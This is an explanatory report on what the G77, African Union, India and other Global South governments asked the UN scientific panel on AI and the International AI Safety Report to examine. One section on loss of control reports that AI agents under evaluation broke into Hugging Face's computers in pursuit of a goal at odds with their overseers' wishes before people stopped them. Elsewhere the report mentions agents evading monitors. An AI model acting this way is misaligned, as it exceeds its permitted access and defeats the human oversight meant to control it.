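# What the Global South wants international AI assessments to examine

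## What are international AI assessments, and why does their scope matter?

International AI assessments are reports in which experts from many countries review research on artificial intelligence for governments. Two appear regularly. The International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report) grew out of a summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The other is produced by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Developing countries pressed for the UN panel to study economic development, the digital divide, work and the taking of data from their populations. Its reports also have to cover many other subjects, including the dangers of the most advanced AI systems.

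### What a scientific assessment does

The researchers who write a scientific assessment review published studies and don't run new experiments. They work out where the findings agree or conflict, and state how sure they are of their conclusions. Governments decide how to respond.

The most commonly cited model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, which has 195 member governments. Its authors use fixed terms for degrees of certainty and note where the literature holds more than one view (IPCC, 2024). They may discuss a policy's effects but do not tell governments which policy to adopt, and their work is a basis for the UN climate negotiations (IPCC, 2021).

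The General Assembly borrowed this formula for AI. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that set up the UN panel, requires the experts to give governments one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. Both AI bodies also have a way of handling disagreement. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), an official notice on the project, requires the AI Safety Report to show where and why experts differ and allows it to record dissenting views. The UN panel works by broad agreement, and its preliminary report of July 2026 noted that it expects no member to endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

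Assessors depend on published research, so their assessments have the same gaps. The UN panel found that most evidence on the effects of AI comes from rich, English-speaking settings, and economists have mostly studied advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. A government that asks how AI affects street traders or smallholder farmers may learn only that few people have studied the question. That is still worth knowing, and the panel counts identifying urgent gaps among its tasks, but including a subject in an assessment does not produce the studies needed to assess it.

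### The AI Safety Report and the UN panel

The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared account of the science of advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024. Full reports have followed roughly yearly, the first in January 2025 and the second, the International AI Safety Report (2026), on 3 February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in India. Two shorter "Key Updates" came out between them, in the autumn of 2025.

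More than 30 people write the AI Safety Report, and they have full discretion over the text. Government-nominated advisers comment on drafts, but only on technical matters. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries sent an adviser, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the UN also sent advisers. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, is not among the 29 countries.

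The AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed this further to "emerging risks", those that arise where AI is most capable. They dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had addressed, but kept a chapter on jobs. They chose the narrower scope partly to complement the work of others, including the UN panel.

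The UN panel has a different origin. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened a temporary advisory body on AI, which proposed a scientific panel and a global forum for governments. Governments accepted both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The forum, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which the panel presents its report.

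More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the panel's 40 seats. The Secretary-General recommended a list, and the General Assembly appointed the members for three years. Their term began on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara, writing for the UN Information Center in Washington. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be a UN employee. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one; the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Eight members are nationals of African countries. Oweke writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four members have their main job at large US technology companies, and questions whether the panel can be kept free of the industry's influence.

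The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a remit to cover the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, excluding military uses. This is a much wider remit than the AI Safety Report's. Between annual reports, the Panel's members may issue thematic briefs. They published the first, about AI agents that escape human direction, on 21 September 2026 and summarised it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, according to the web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report*.

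Some of the same people have worked on both the AI Safety Report and the UN panel, so the two are not rival camps of safety researchers and development experts. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, both members of the panel, were senior advisers on the 2026 report.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2024 | Governments adopt the Global Digital Compact | UN General Assembly |
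| January 2025 | Bengio's team publishes the first AI Safety Report | UK government |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly creates the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, by consensus | United Nations |
| 25 September 2025 | Governments launch the Global Dialogue in New York; the call for panel members opens | United Nations |
| 3 February 2026 | Bengio's team publishes the second AI Safety Report | International AI Safety Report |
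| 12 February 2026 | The panel members' terms begin | Minkara |
| 3 March 2026 | The panel meets for the first time and elects its co-chairs | United Nations |
| 1 July 2026 | The panel publishes its preliminary report | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, Geneva | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| 21 September 2026 | The panel issues its first thematic brief | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
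| May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue planned, New York | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |

### Who speaks for the Global South

At the UN, developing countries usually negotiate through the Group of 77 and China, or G77. It began with 77 countries in 1964 and kept the name as it grew. Oweke, who used to represent the bloc in AI negotiations, says it has 134 members. The African Union is made up of the continent's 55 states. Nearly all of them also belong to the G77, but the Union can take its own positions.

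"Global South" is a looser term than either, because no treaty or official list settles who belongs. Singapore is in the G77 and is one of the world's richest countries. Mexico left the G77 in the 1990s, yet most people who use the label would still include it. China fits the label worst, because it negotiates alongside the G77 but institutions based there produced 35 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 13 from all other countries combined, according to figures that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites. A government with its own AI industry and a government with no large data centre can support the same G77 statement but want different things from it.

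### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the newest model behind a leading chatbot. The software that has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease is not frontier AI, because it does only one job. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as a pandemic that could follow if a small group with little training used an AI system to design and release a dangerous virus. In July 2026, the UN panel reported that studies indicate AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed for such an attack, but that the extent of the danger is poorly understood.

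Loss of control is one route to catastrophe. In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined it as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". The incident that prompted the brief suggests how this could start. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bengio said that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: a goal at odds with what people wanted, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. People stopped the agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

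### Why scope is contested

The UN panel has too little time and money to cover everything its remit allows. Its members first met on 3 March 2026 and published on 1 July, just under four months later, whereas an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years. They live on different continents and meet mostly online. Oweke points out that they also had to devise their own working methods as they went, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources and otherwise encouraged voluntary contributions.

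The UN panel's preliminary report has 46 pages before the references, and its findings on seven broad domains take up 18 of them. The chapter on economic implications is about a page long. The AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, which has a narrower scope and roughly three times the space, gives about five pages to the labour market alone. The UN panel told readers that it had concentrated on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but governments can differ on which are most pressing. A health ministry whose patients speak Tigrinya, a language that machine translation handles badly, might put medical mistranslation near the top. Officials in a country with large AI companies might start with cyberattacks or with AI agents that evade their monitors.

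Thematic briefs relieve some of the pressure, but Oweke notes that they undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual report and also take up the time of the same 40 people. In July the panel named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among its likely subjects. The Hugging Face break-in happened afterwards, and the first brief was about that.

What the panel examines can also affect what governments do next. The IPCC is the precedent, since climate negotiators rely on it heavily. The AI panel can influence governments through the Global Dialogue. According to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the Dialogue's new co-chairs could use the panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for their consultations and for the structure of the 2027 meeting.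 Under the founding resolution, the co-chairs are also to seek agreement among governments on priority areas for international AI governance. The result feeds into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel continues in its present form.

The panel's work could also influence funding. The UN General Assembly declared that this work would help to improve programmes that build AI capacity, and it encouraged UN agencies to take the work into account when they offer countries tailored assistance. A ministry applying for help could cite a gap that the panel has documented, such as a lack of computing power or of data for African languages. This influence is reasonable to expect but not yet established. Only one Global Dialogue has taken place, and the Assembly's encouragement leaves agencies free to spend their money elsewhere.

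The choice of subjects matters more to poorer countries because they have fewer other sources of analysis. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most governments, including many in advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves. It also cited a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Officials in the United States or China can commission studies of subjects the panel leaves out, but officials in Malawi may have to rely on what it publishes.

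The panel has limited space and time, which is why wider membership raises a concern. If a body with members from every region gives more attention to development, work and data, it may give less to the risks that could do the most damage. What did the countries of the Global South ask international assessors to examine, and did they get it at the expense of attention to catastrophic risk?

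## What did the G77 ask the UN panel to examine?

The G77 made most of its requests in three statements between January and March 2025, before diplomats had a draft resolution to negotiate. The Global Digital Compact had left the terms of the panel and the Global Dialogue open, and the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain were consulting governments on them. Iraq read out the bloc's statements. Kenya's diplomats negotiated on the bloc's behalf for eight months, and the Group of 77 (2025) thanked them when the General Assembly adopted the resolution in August. Tony Oweke was then a digital adviser at Kenya's UN mission, according to his Council on Foreign Relations staff profile, *Tony Oweke*.

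### From the digital divide to a list of themes

The Group of 77 (2025) began its 17 January statement with the digital divide, the gap between those who can use digital technology and those who cannot. It argued that many developing countries lack the connectivity, skills and expertise to benefit from AI. It wanted the panel to inform governments well enough that they could use AI for sustainable development. The statement does not contain the word "risk". The bloc came closest to discussing risk when it asked for AI that is reliable, explainable and responsible, and when it warned that AI could widen the divide.

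On 19 February the Group of 77 (2025) was much more specific. It proposed eight themes under three headings.

| Heading | Theme | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | AI for the Sustainable Development Goals | How AI could help to meet the 17 targets that governments set for 2030, on poverty, health, education and so on |
| Opportunities | Interoperability of AI systems | Whether systems from different makers and countries can work together |
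| Opportunities | Mapping and surveying current AI capabilities | What AI can do now |
| Opportunities | Emerging trends and breakthroughs | What AI may be able to do soon |
| Opportunities | Global efforts to close digital divides and improve connectivity | Whether existing programmes work |
| Risks | "Potential risks of emerging systems" | The bloc gave no further detail |
| Governance | Gaps in AI governance | Where rules or institutions are missing |
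| Governance | Areas for international cooperation | Where governments could act together |

Five themes concern opportunities and one concerns risks. The one on risks is very general and does not separate, say, cyberattacks, AI-aided biological attacks and loss of control. This is fair evidence that the bloc's diplomats had put more effort into working out what they wanted to learn about AI's benefits than about its dangers, and the January statement also suggests this.

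The fact that five of the eight themes are opportunities is weak evidence that the G77 wanted to keep risks off the agenda. The bloc introduced the themes as potential ones that "include but are not limited to" the eight. Two of the five opportunities, the survey of capabilities and the search for breakthroughs, would be just as useful to someone studying risks, because judging whether AI helps people make a virus requires knowing what AI can do. In the same statement, the bloc asked for annual reports on "AI capabilities, risks, and policy gaps", a list that includes risks but not opportunities, so counting topics there would lead to the opposite conclusion.

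Besides the concerns of safety researchers, the February list omits two subjects that developing countries have since taken up, work and the taking of data. The panel could have examined jobs under the Sustainable Development Goal on decent work, but the bloc did not name jobs in any of the three statements. The Group of 77 (2025) called for fair access to data at the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025, and the Group of 77 (2026) asked in April 2026 for the Dialogue to consider the labour market.

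*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written by academics with no seat in the negotiations, divided the subject in similar proportions to the G77. It suggested four working groups, covering capabilities and risks, economic and social impacts, access to AI, and the Sustainable Development Goals. Only the first would have dealt mainly with the dangers of advanced systems, but the proposal gave that group a much fuller brief than the G77 had. The group was to cover malicious use, malfunction and loss of control, agree on a definition of risk, and propose thresholds for evaluating it.

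### New studies and a focus on development

In February the bloc also asked the panel to review existing research, as the IPCC does, and to go further by commissioning studies to fill gaps in knowledge, "particularly for developing countries".

If nobody has measured whether AI-generated crop advice raises the incomes of cassava farmers, a panel with the power to commission research could pay a team to collect the data and use the results in a later report. The G77 did not say who would fund such studies. Fieldwork is expensive and often takes more than a year. The panel would also have to judge the studies it commissioned alongside everyone else's.

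The facilitators included a version of this idea in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a summary of the consultations so far. The paper suggested that the panel "initiate targeted research on capacity-building gaps". This was narrower than the bloc's request, because it would cover what countries lack to use and govern AI but probably not how AI affects farmers' incomes. Governments eventually gave the panel a mandate to analyse existing research.

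The Group of 77 (2025) responded to the elements paper on 14 March, its last chance to comment before the facilitators wrote a first draft. It said that the panel and the Dialogue should keep their focus "in the area of sustainable development". The UN uses that term to cover economic, social and environmental matters, so the phrase rules out few civilian subjects, but it could affect which ones get priority. On a strict reading, evidence that an AI agent had evaded its monitors would matter only for its effect on development. On a looser reading, development is the purpose of all the panel's work, and a pandemic or the failure of a national payment system would easily qualify because either could undo years of progress.

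The bloc did not say which reading it meant. Later in the statement, it asked for assessments of "AI's risks, opportunities, and governance", listing risks first. It also told the facilitators that a longer written version would include its proposed themes for the working groups, so the February list may not have been final.

The G77 also asked the panel for practical help, including fellowships or training programmes to prepare more people from the Global South to take part. It cited scholarships at the IPCC and similar schemes at IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity. Besides the annual reports, it wanted special reports and quarterly digests on particular themes.

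### Who would choose the questions

Some of the bloc's firmest language in March was about who would run the panel. It proposed a plenary of government representatives, a small leadership bureau elected by governments, and working groups of independent scientists who would carry out the assessments. Developing countries would have fair representation at every level. In February, the bloc had also mentioned an executive or steering committee.

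The G77 modelled this on the IPCC. Oweke explains that governments at the IPCC and IPBES help to define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts weigh the evidence and write the reports. Government representatives go through the IPCC's summaries line by line before approving them, according to Lahn (2020) in *Changing climate change*.

The G77 did not specify its plenary's powers, but the comparison with the IPCC implies that governments could have influenced what the assessments covered. Governments that thought AI's effect on farm work was more urgent than deceptive behaviour in chatbots could have argued for a chapter on farm work before scientists began writing. The bloc's members make up almost 70 per cent of the UN, so they would have had great influence in a plenary of all member states. However, they could not have outvoted the others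 if the panel had adopted the IPCC's practice of deciding by consensus.

The G77 said the panel needed to balance "political legitimacy and scientific credibility", and that this required separate roles for governments and scientists. Legitimacy here means that governments accept the panel's work as a fair basis for their own decisions, and they will find that work harder to dismiss if they helped choose the questions.

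Others had made a similar point about buy-in. Experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) and Oxford researchers concluded that global political support depends on broad inclusion, though they doubted that any single institution could meet every need. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a proposal for a large machine-learning conference to help build such consensus, also describes the IPCC's involvement of governments as deliberate and useful, provided that boundaries protect the scientists. Ressa, the panel's co-chair, gave a further reason when she briefed the General Assembly in June 2026. She said that independence had been contentious because the Global South knows what it is to depend on systems it did not build and cannot inspect, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear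 a briefing* (2026).

The proposed structure also explains why the bloc rejected a selection committee. The facilitators had suggested an open nomination process "overseen by a selection committee", without saying who would sit on it. The G77 called the committee "unnecessary". Under the bloc's plan, governments would nominate and elect the bureau, and scientists would join through agreed criteria, so a committee would have nothing to do. This argument depends on accepting the rest of the plan. The dispute was over who would have the final say on membership, and an independent committee would have taken some of that power from governments.

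The question stayed open for months. A later draft included an independent committee, but the next moved back towards selection by states. Staff at Global Partners Digital, a civil-society group, called the change a regression in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). They also reported in June that the G77 still could not support the text. Some members wanted more than the bloc had asked for in March. Rahimi-Midani recounts with some alarm in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) that Iran insisted the choice of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States".

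### Could governments bend the science?

Rahimi-Midani worried that political bargaining would override scientific merit, and the IPCC's history gives that worry some support. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that the IPCC's consensus procedure had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred cautious estimates, and that its reports had tended to understate the pace of climate change. They expected similar pressure on an AI body because the companies building the most advanced systems have commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks.

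That pressure would probably not come from small developing countries. Any government can hold up a text when a body decides by consensus, and the United States and China would both have been entitled to seats in a plenary of all UN members. A structure meant to give Malawi a say in what the panel examined would therefore also have let the largest AI powers hold up its findings. The G77 did not address this problem in its three statements, and it would have been awkward to raise because China negotiates alongside the bloc.

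Even so, IPCC scientists have changed the question they examine, with governments overseeing their work. Lahn compared the IPCC's 2007 assessment with the one it published in 2013 and 2014. The 2007 assessment dealt with how to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a chosen level, while the later one introduced a carbon budget, a fixed limit on the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before they must stop. The budget supported calls to phase out emissions and sharpened disputes over which countries should cut most. Lahn found that the idea became influential through the IPCC's ordinary assessment work, not because activists imposed it from outside.

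*The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) criticizes the IPCC more harshly, arguing that its key problem is control by government representatives with political interests. But it concedes that this design was probably good in the early years, when political support was critical. Political support is similarly critical for an AI panel in its first year, which somewhat helps the G77's case.

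Morse and Oxford colleagues proposed a plan to get governments' support without the delay of the IPCC's consensus rule, since a panel that reports every year cannot spend long negotiating sentences. A council of 40 elected states would approve the experts and the annual report. Any state on the council could add a footnote to record its dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, which would make it hard for one or two governments to weaken a finding. Nobody employed by a government or a company could join the expert committee.

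Oweke recalls a milder demand than the one the bloc made in March. He writes that developing countries argued for a tenuous link through which governments would give administrative and governance guidance, and for more involvement in nominating experts. The bloc may have softened its position during the talks, and in August it spoke of its own "considerable flexibility". Global North countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to Oweke. The European Union told the Assembly that it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The resulting panel has no plenary of governments.

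When the Group of 77 joined the consensus, it listed the priorities it had been unwilling to compromise on. Capacity building came "first and foremost", followed by a meaningful part in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity under a strong intergovernmental framework. The list includes no research subjects, which suggests that the bloc cared more about getting practical support and keeping a say in the process than about exactly which subjects the panel would examine.

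### What the bloc asked once the panel existed

When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States objected to the panel and asked for a recorded vote, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The appointments passed 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Uruguay, speaking for the G77, regretted that a vote had been held.

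The Group of 77 (2026) repeated that the panel should assess the risks, opportunities and governance of AI. It also wanted "advice aimed at ensuring fair, equitable, enabling, and inclusive access to AI". Developing countries would use the panel's guidance to become more technologically independent, manage risks, close capacity gaps and write their own policies. Uruguay also called for affordable financing, technology transfer and fair access to data, but as goals for cooperation between governments rather than subjects for the panel.

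The request for advice may conflict with the rule that the panel's summary report must not prescribe policy. The experts can report that access to computing power is unequal and review which programmes have narrowed the gap, but telling governments how to make access fair comes closer to prescribing policy.

At the June briefing, Uruguay asked what concrete recommendations the panel was considering to widen access to technology and infrastructure, how innovative financing could work in practice, and how countries could overcome barriers related to intellectual property and data. It also asked how the panel would incorporate regional perspectives while staying impartial. The European Union's delegate asked how the panel would tell governments that its findings called for action without overstepping its mandate. In their closing replies, Bengio spoke mostly about autonomous AI agents and cyberattacks,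 and Ressa about languages, child safety and the panel's independence. Neither addressed financing or intellectual property, although the Assembly's president had said that answers could follow in writing.

The bloc also became more specific about risk that spring, in talks on the programme for the Global Dialogue. On 8 May the Group of 77 (2026) said that AI presents "profound risks" as well as opportunities. It worried about the concentration of data and computing power in a few countries and companies, biased algorithms, surveillance and manipulation, and the erosion of smaller languages. It added that voluntary measures alone could not deal with systemic risks. Five days later the Group of 77 (2026) spoke about unemployment and the energy, water and minerals that AI consumes.

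The bloc made these requests to the Dialogue, not the panel, but they help fill in the "risks" heading that it had left almost empty in February 2025. Most of the dangers it named concern unfair treatment, dependence and exclusion. It asked for meaningful human oversight, especially where AI affects people's rights and well-being, but did not mention biological attacks or the loss of control over advanced systems. In Geneva in July, the Group of 77 (2026) described AI as "first and foremost, a development issue".

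### The South Centre's research agenda

A more detailed set of questions came from the South Centre, a Geneva-based research organisation whose members are developing countries. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) set out three priorities for the panel in April 2026, about three months before the panel's first report. Danish works on sustainable development and climate change at the Centre, but the paper does not represent the views of the Centre or its member states.

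The first priority is AI's impact on economies and societies. Danish argues that global averages hide what a developing country needs to know, because countries adopt AI at different speeds and depend on different industries. The panel should find out who pays for AI's expansion and who gains from it. It could examine, for example, whether companies profit by making workers more productive or by replacing them. Danish also asks it to estimate the value that AI companies take from the Global South's data.

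The second is access to AI and the sharing of its benefits. Benefit sharing means that people and countries that contribute to AI, for instance with data or labour, receive part of what others earn from it. Danish wants the panel to study how access to AI models, particularly frontier models, is changing, and who is financing data centres and where. The panel should then assess whether existing benefit-sharing arrangements work or whether countries need new ones. Governments could follow progress with a set of indicators.

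The third is the fragmentation of AI governance. Many international forums now discuss AI, often with overlapping agendas and sometimes contradictory approaches. A small foreign ministry cannot send staff to all of them. Danish asks the panel to map these forums, record who takes part, and check whether they reflect the priorities of developing countries.

Researchers could start on much of this agenda, since they can count forums and trace investment in data centres. Other parts go beyond what a scientific panel can do. Danish wants the panel to advocate for resources so that developing countries can participate in AI governance, and to make those countries' sovereign policy choices part of its work. If the panel campaigned for funding, governments that disagreed would have an easy reason to question its other findings.

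The three priorities do not include catastrophic risk. Danish supports guardrails against harm in general terms, but treats frontier models mainly as something developing countries need access to, and AI safety as one of the subjects too many forums are discussing.

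## What did the African Union, India and Brazil each press for?

The G77 spoke for 134 countries, so its statements leave out much of what individual members wanted. African governments, India and Brazil all supported the bloc's position on the UN panel, but their circumstances and aims differ. India is building data centres and wants AI systems of its own. Most African countries depend on systems built by foreign companies. Brazil has campaigned for the UN to lead on AI governance and for developers to share their technology openly.

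Few documents from the African Union, India or Brazil concern the panel itself. Neither India nor the African Group, through which African states coordinate at the UN, seems to have published its own statement during the 2025 negotiations, when the G77 spoke for nearly all of these countries. Governments said what they wanted from the panel when its co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. Their other demands appear in strategies and summit declarations about AI governance in general, some of which predate the panel.

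### The African Union's plans for its own research

The most detailed African document is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The Union's Executive Council adopted it in Accra in July 2024, two months before governments agreed to create a UN panel, so it contains no requests to the panel. In it, the Union told its own Commission to conduct "African-led research to assess the short-, medium-, and long-term risks of AI", covering people, societies, economies, the labour market and value systems.

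The Union also planned an expert group on AI, peace and security, and a centre of excellence to analyse risks to democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. An African index would track how ready each country was to use AI. The Commission was also to list the research centres and think tanks working on AI across the continent.

The African Union's strategy calls for African researchers to be in charge because Africa does relatively little AI research, so the systems it uses come from places with other languages, infrastructure and customs, and may not suit it. Developers also usually take their training data from developed countries. The African Union noted that all the world's supercomputers were in just 30 countries in 2023, and argued that most investment in African AI should come from African governments and companies, so that the continent would control its own systems. It also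 planned to ask foreign companies, among others, for money and technical help, since they often profit from data that African users generate.

Its list of the main risks has four groups:

- Environmental risks include carbon emissions, electronic waste and the use of fresh water to cool data centres in dry regions.
- System-level risks are bias and the misuse of personal data.
- Structural risks include job losses, wider gender gaps, the AI divide and the use of creative work without regard to intellectual property.
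- Risks to African values include disinformation, foreign interference in elections and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

Assessors from outside the continent would be most likely to miss the last group. For example, a company could train a model on recordings of traditional healing practices and sell the model without crediting or paying the people who developed those practices. Few researchers could notice this without knowing the community.

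### Safety and existential risk in the African strategy

The African Union gave safety its own section and proposed a yearly African conference on AI safety and security. However, it defined a safe and secure system mainly in terms of cybersecurity: malicious outsiders cannot get in, data does not leak, and operators quickly find and contain any breach. An AI agent could meet that definition and still pursue the wrong goal.

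The African Union also named threats drawn from a British government paper on generative AI, including cyberattacks, the erosion of trust in public institutions, and physical dangers as companies and armies build AI into infrastructure and weapons. It described how AI could escalate a war. If a system wrongly predicts an attack, one state raises its military readiness, its rival does the same, and each treats the other's response as confirmation. The UN panel could not examine this risk because its mandate excludes military uses.

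In a passage on Africa's role in global governance, the African Union asked its Commission to lead the continent's participation in debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI". An existential risk threatens humanity's survival or would permanently ruin its prospects, so it is at least as severe as any "catastrophic risk". The Union did not say there which risks it meant, and its list of main risks includes neither AI-aided biological attacks nor loss of control.

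The wording suggests that the Union thought Africans should be heard on existential risk but did not yet have a view on how likely it was. The surrounding text is about attendance. African delegates miss meetings because most take place in expensive cities in rich countries, and some technical sessions are hard to follow without specialist training. The Union proposed training diplomats and agreeing on common positions before major events.

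In April 2025, while diplomats in New York were negotiating over the panel, African leaders met in Kigali for the Global AI Summit on Africa. The summit's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) aims to make African economies more innovative and competitive, make the continent a leader in ethical and inclusive AI, and promote responsible design and governance. The summit's published list of signatories includes the African Union and 52 of its 55 members, including South Africa.

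Most of the commitments are to build AI capacity. They include a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, computing centres across the continent under African control, and an Africa AI Council, according to *Artificial Intelligence & Technology In International Law* (2025), a newsletter from CIL, a research centre at the National University of Singapore. The signatories also promised frameworks for open data and strong data governance, two aims that can conflict. If an agriculture ministry publishes its soil and harvest records, a start-up in Kigali can build a product with them, but so can a large foreign company with far more computing power.

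### What African governments asked of the panel

Six African governments spoke individually at the June 2026 briefing, but nobody spoke for the African Group, according to the automatic transcript from UN Transcripts. Uganda made the most specific requests. It wanted the panel to investigate how countries could share fairly in the profits from AI, and complained that the Global South was serving as a source of raw data for others. It also asked how the panel would use local datasets and African expertise.

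Uganda added that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. This is both a development problem and a safety problem. A laboratory would need computing power, trained staff and access to the model to check whether it gives sound medical advice in Luganda or whether it helps people make a virus. The tests would differ, and the virus tests would also require specialists in biology.

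Morocco wanted the panel to describe what AI does for development "and not just the ensuing risks". It asked the panel to identify the gap between countries and explain how to close it, but warned that some countries have almost no data on it. Morocco valued an independent source because, it said, governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that make it.

Other African governments cared about how the panel would handle evidence. Kenya asked it to examine practical effects sector by sector, because AI in a hospital raises different questions from AI on a farm or in a bank. It also mentioned job losses and the need for independent checks on increasingly complex models. Ethiopia asked what gaps in method the panel had encountered and how it had handled them. Egypt asked how the assessments would reflect shortages of infrastructure and computing power, and how the panel might encourage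 research partnerships between rich and poor countries.

Algeria's concerns were the closest to those of frontier-safety researchers. Its delegate said that many experts were warning about AI systems "becoming too powerful and too autonomous", that competition and profit drove companies, and that governments took much longer to act. Algeria evidently still wanted the benefits of AI, because the delegate then asked where developing countries should put their limited resources so as not to miss out.

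These six national statements do not amount to an African position. South Africa did not speak in June. At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, it called for Africa to take part in AI research and governance, according to Channel Africa's *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance*. Whitehead's *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that the country also wanted the UN to commit to a global framework for governing AI. As the two outlets described them, these demands were about who should research and govern AI, and named no subjects for the panel to examine.

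### India asked for equal attention to benefits

In June, India made the clearest statement of any of these governments on how the panel should divide its attention. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, its UN ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), said that risks deserved "careful and rigorous examination" but should not become "the sole focus" of the work. He said the panel should give "equal attention" to ways developing countries could benefit. He mentioned public services, education, health care and farm productivity, along with the shortages of infrastructure, data and skills that hold countries back.

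The G77 had never asked for a fixed balance. If the panel took "equal attention" literally, it would have to give about as much space to benefits and obstacles as to all risks combined, from biased hiring software to loss of control. Parvathaneni may have meant only that both sides deserve serious treatment, which few people would dispute. He was trying to influence the report 12 days before the panel published anything, and he did not name any risk that he thought had received too much attention.

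He also asked the panel to keep strictly to its mandate and avoid "policy prescription". India formally endorsed the G77's statement at the same meeting but disagreed with the bloc on this point, as the G77 had just asked for concrete recommendations on access to technology and on financing. Bengio told delegates that he completely agreed with India's reminder, and that the panel does not make recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it, according to UN Transcripts.

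Parvathaneni justified the limit on grounds of credibility. India may also have worried that a panel that told governments to share computing power could tell them to restrict powerful models, which India hopes to build. Channel Africa reported that in September India defended each country's right to develop AI systems that fit its own priorities.

India wants to catch up with the United States and China, partly by building data centres powered by new nuclear plants, and it expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. It is still far behind, because American and Chinese institutions build most of the world's notable models. An assessment that dealt mainly with the dangers of frontier AI could strengthen the case for international limits while India was trying to catch up.

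### What India put on the agenda in New Delhi

India had more control over the agenda when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) covers AI governance in general and does not mention the UN panel. Its seven themes include skills, access to AI resources, energy efficiency, science and economic growth.

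Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, as did the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Brazil and 12 African countries, including Egypt, Kenya and Rwanda, endorsed it, but South Africa and Nigeria did not. The United States and Paraguay endorsed it in the same month that they cast the only votes against appointing the UN panel's members.

The United States could do both because the declaration requires very little of its signatories. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Most of the declaration's practical measures are in separate documents that the signatories "take note of" or "recognize", and nearly all are expressly voluntary. The long list of endorsers is therefore good evidence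 that India found themes nobody objected to, but little evidence of how many governments would pay for them.

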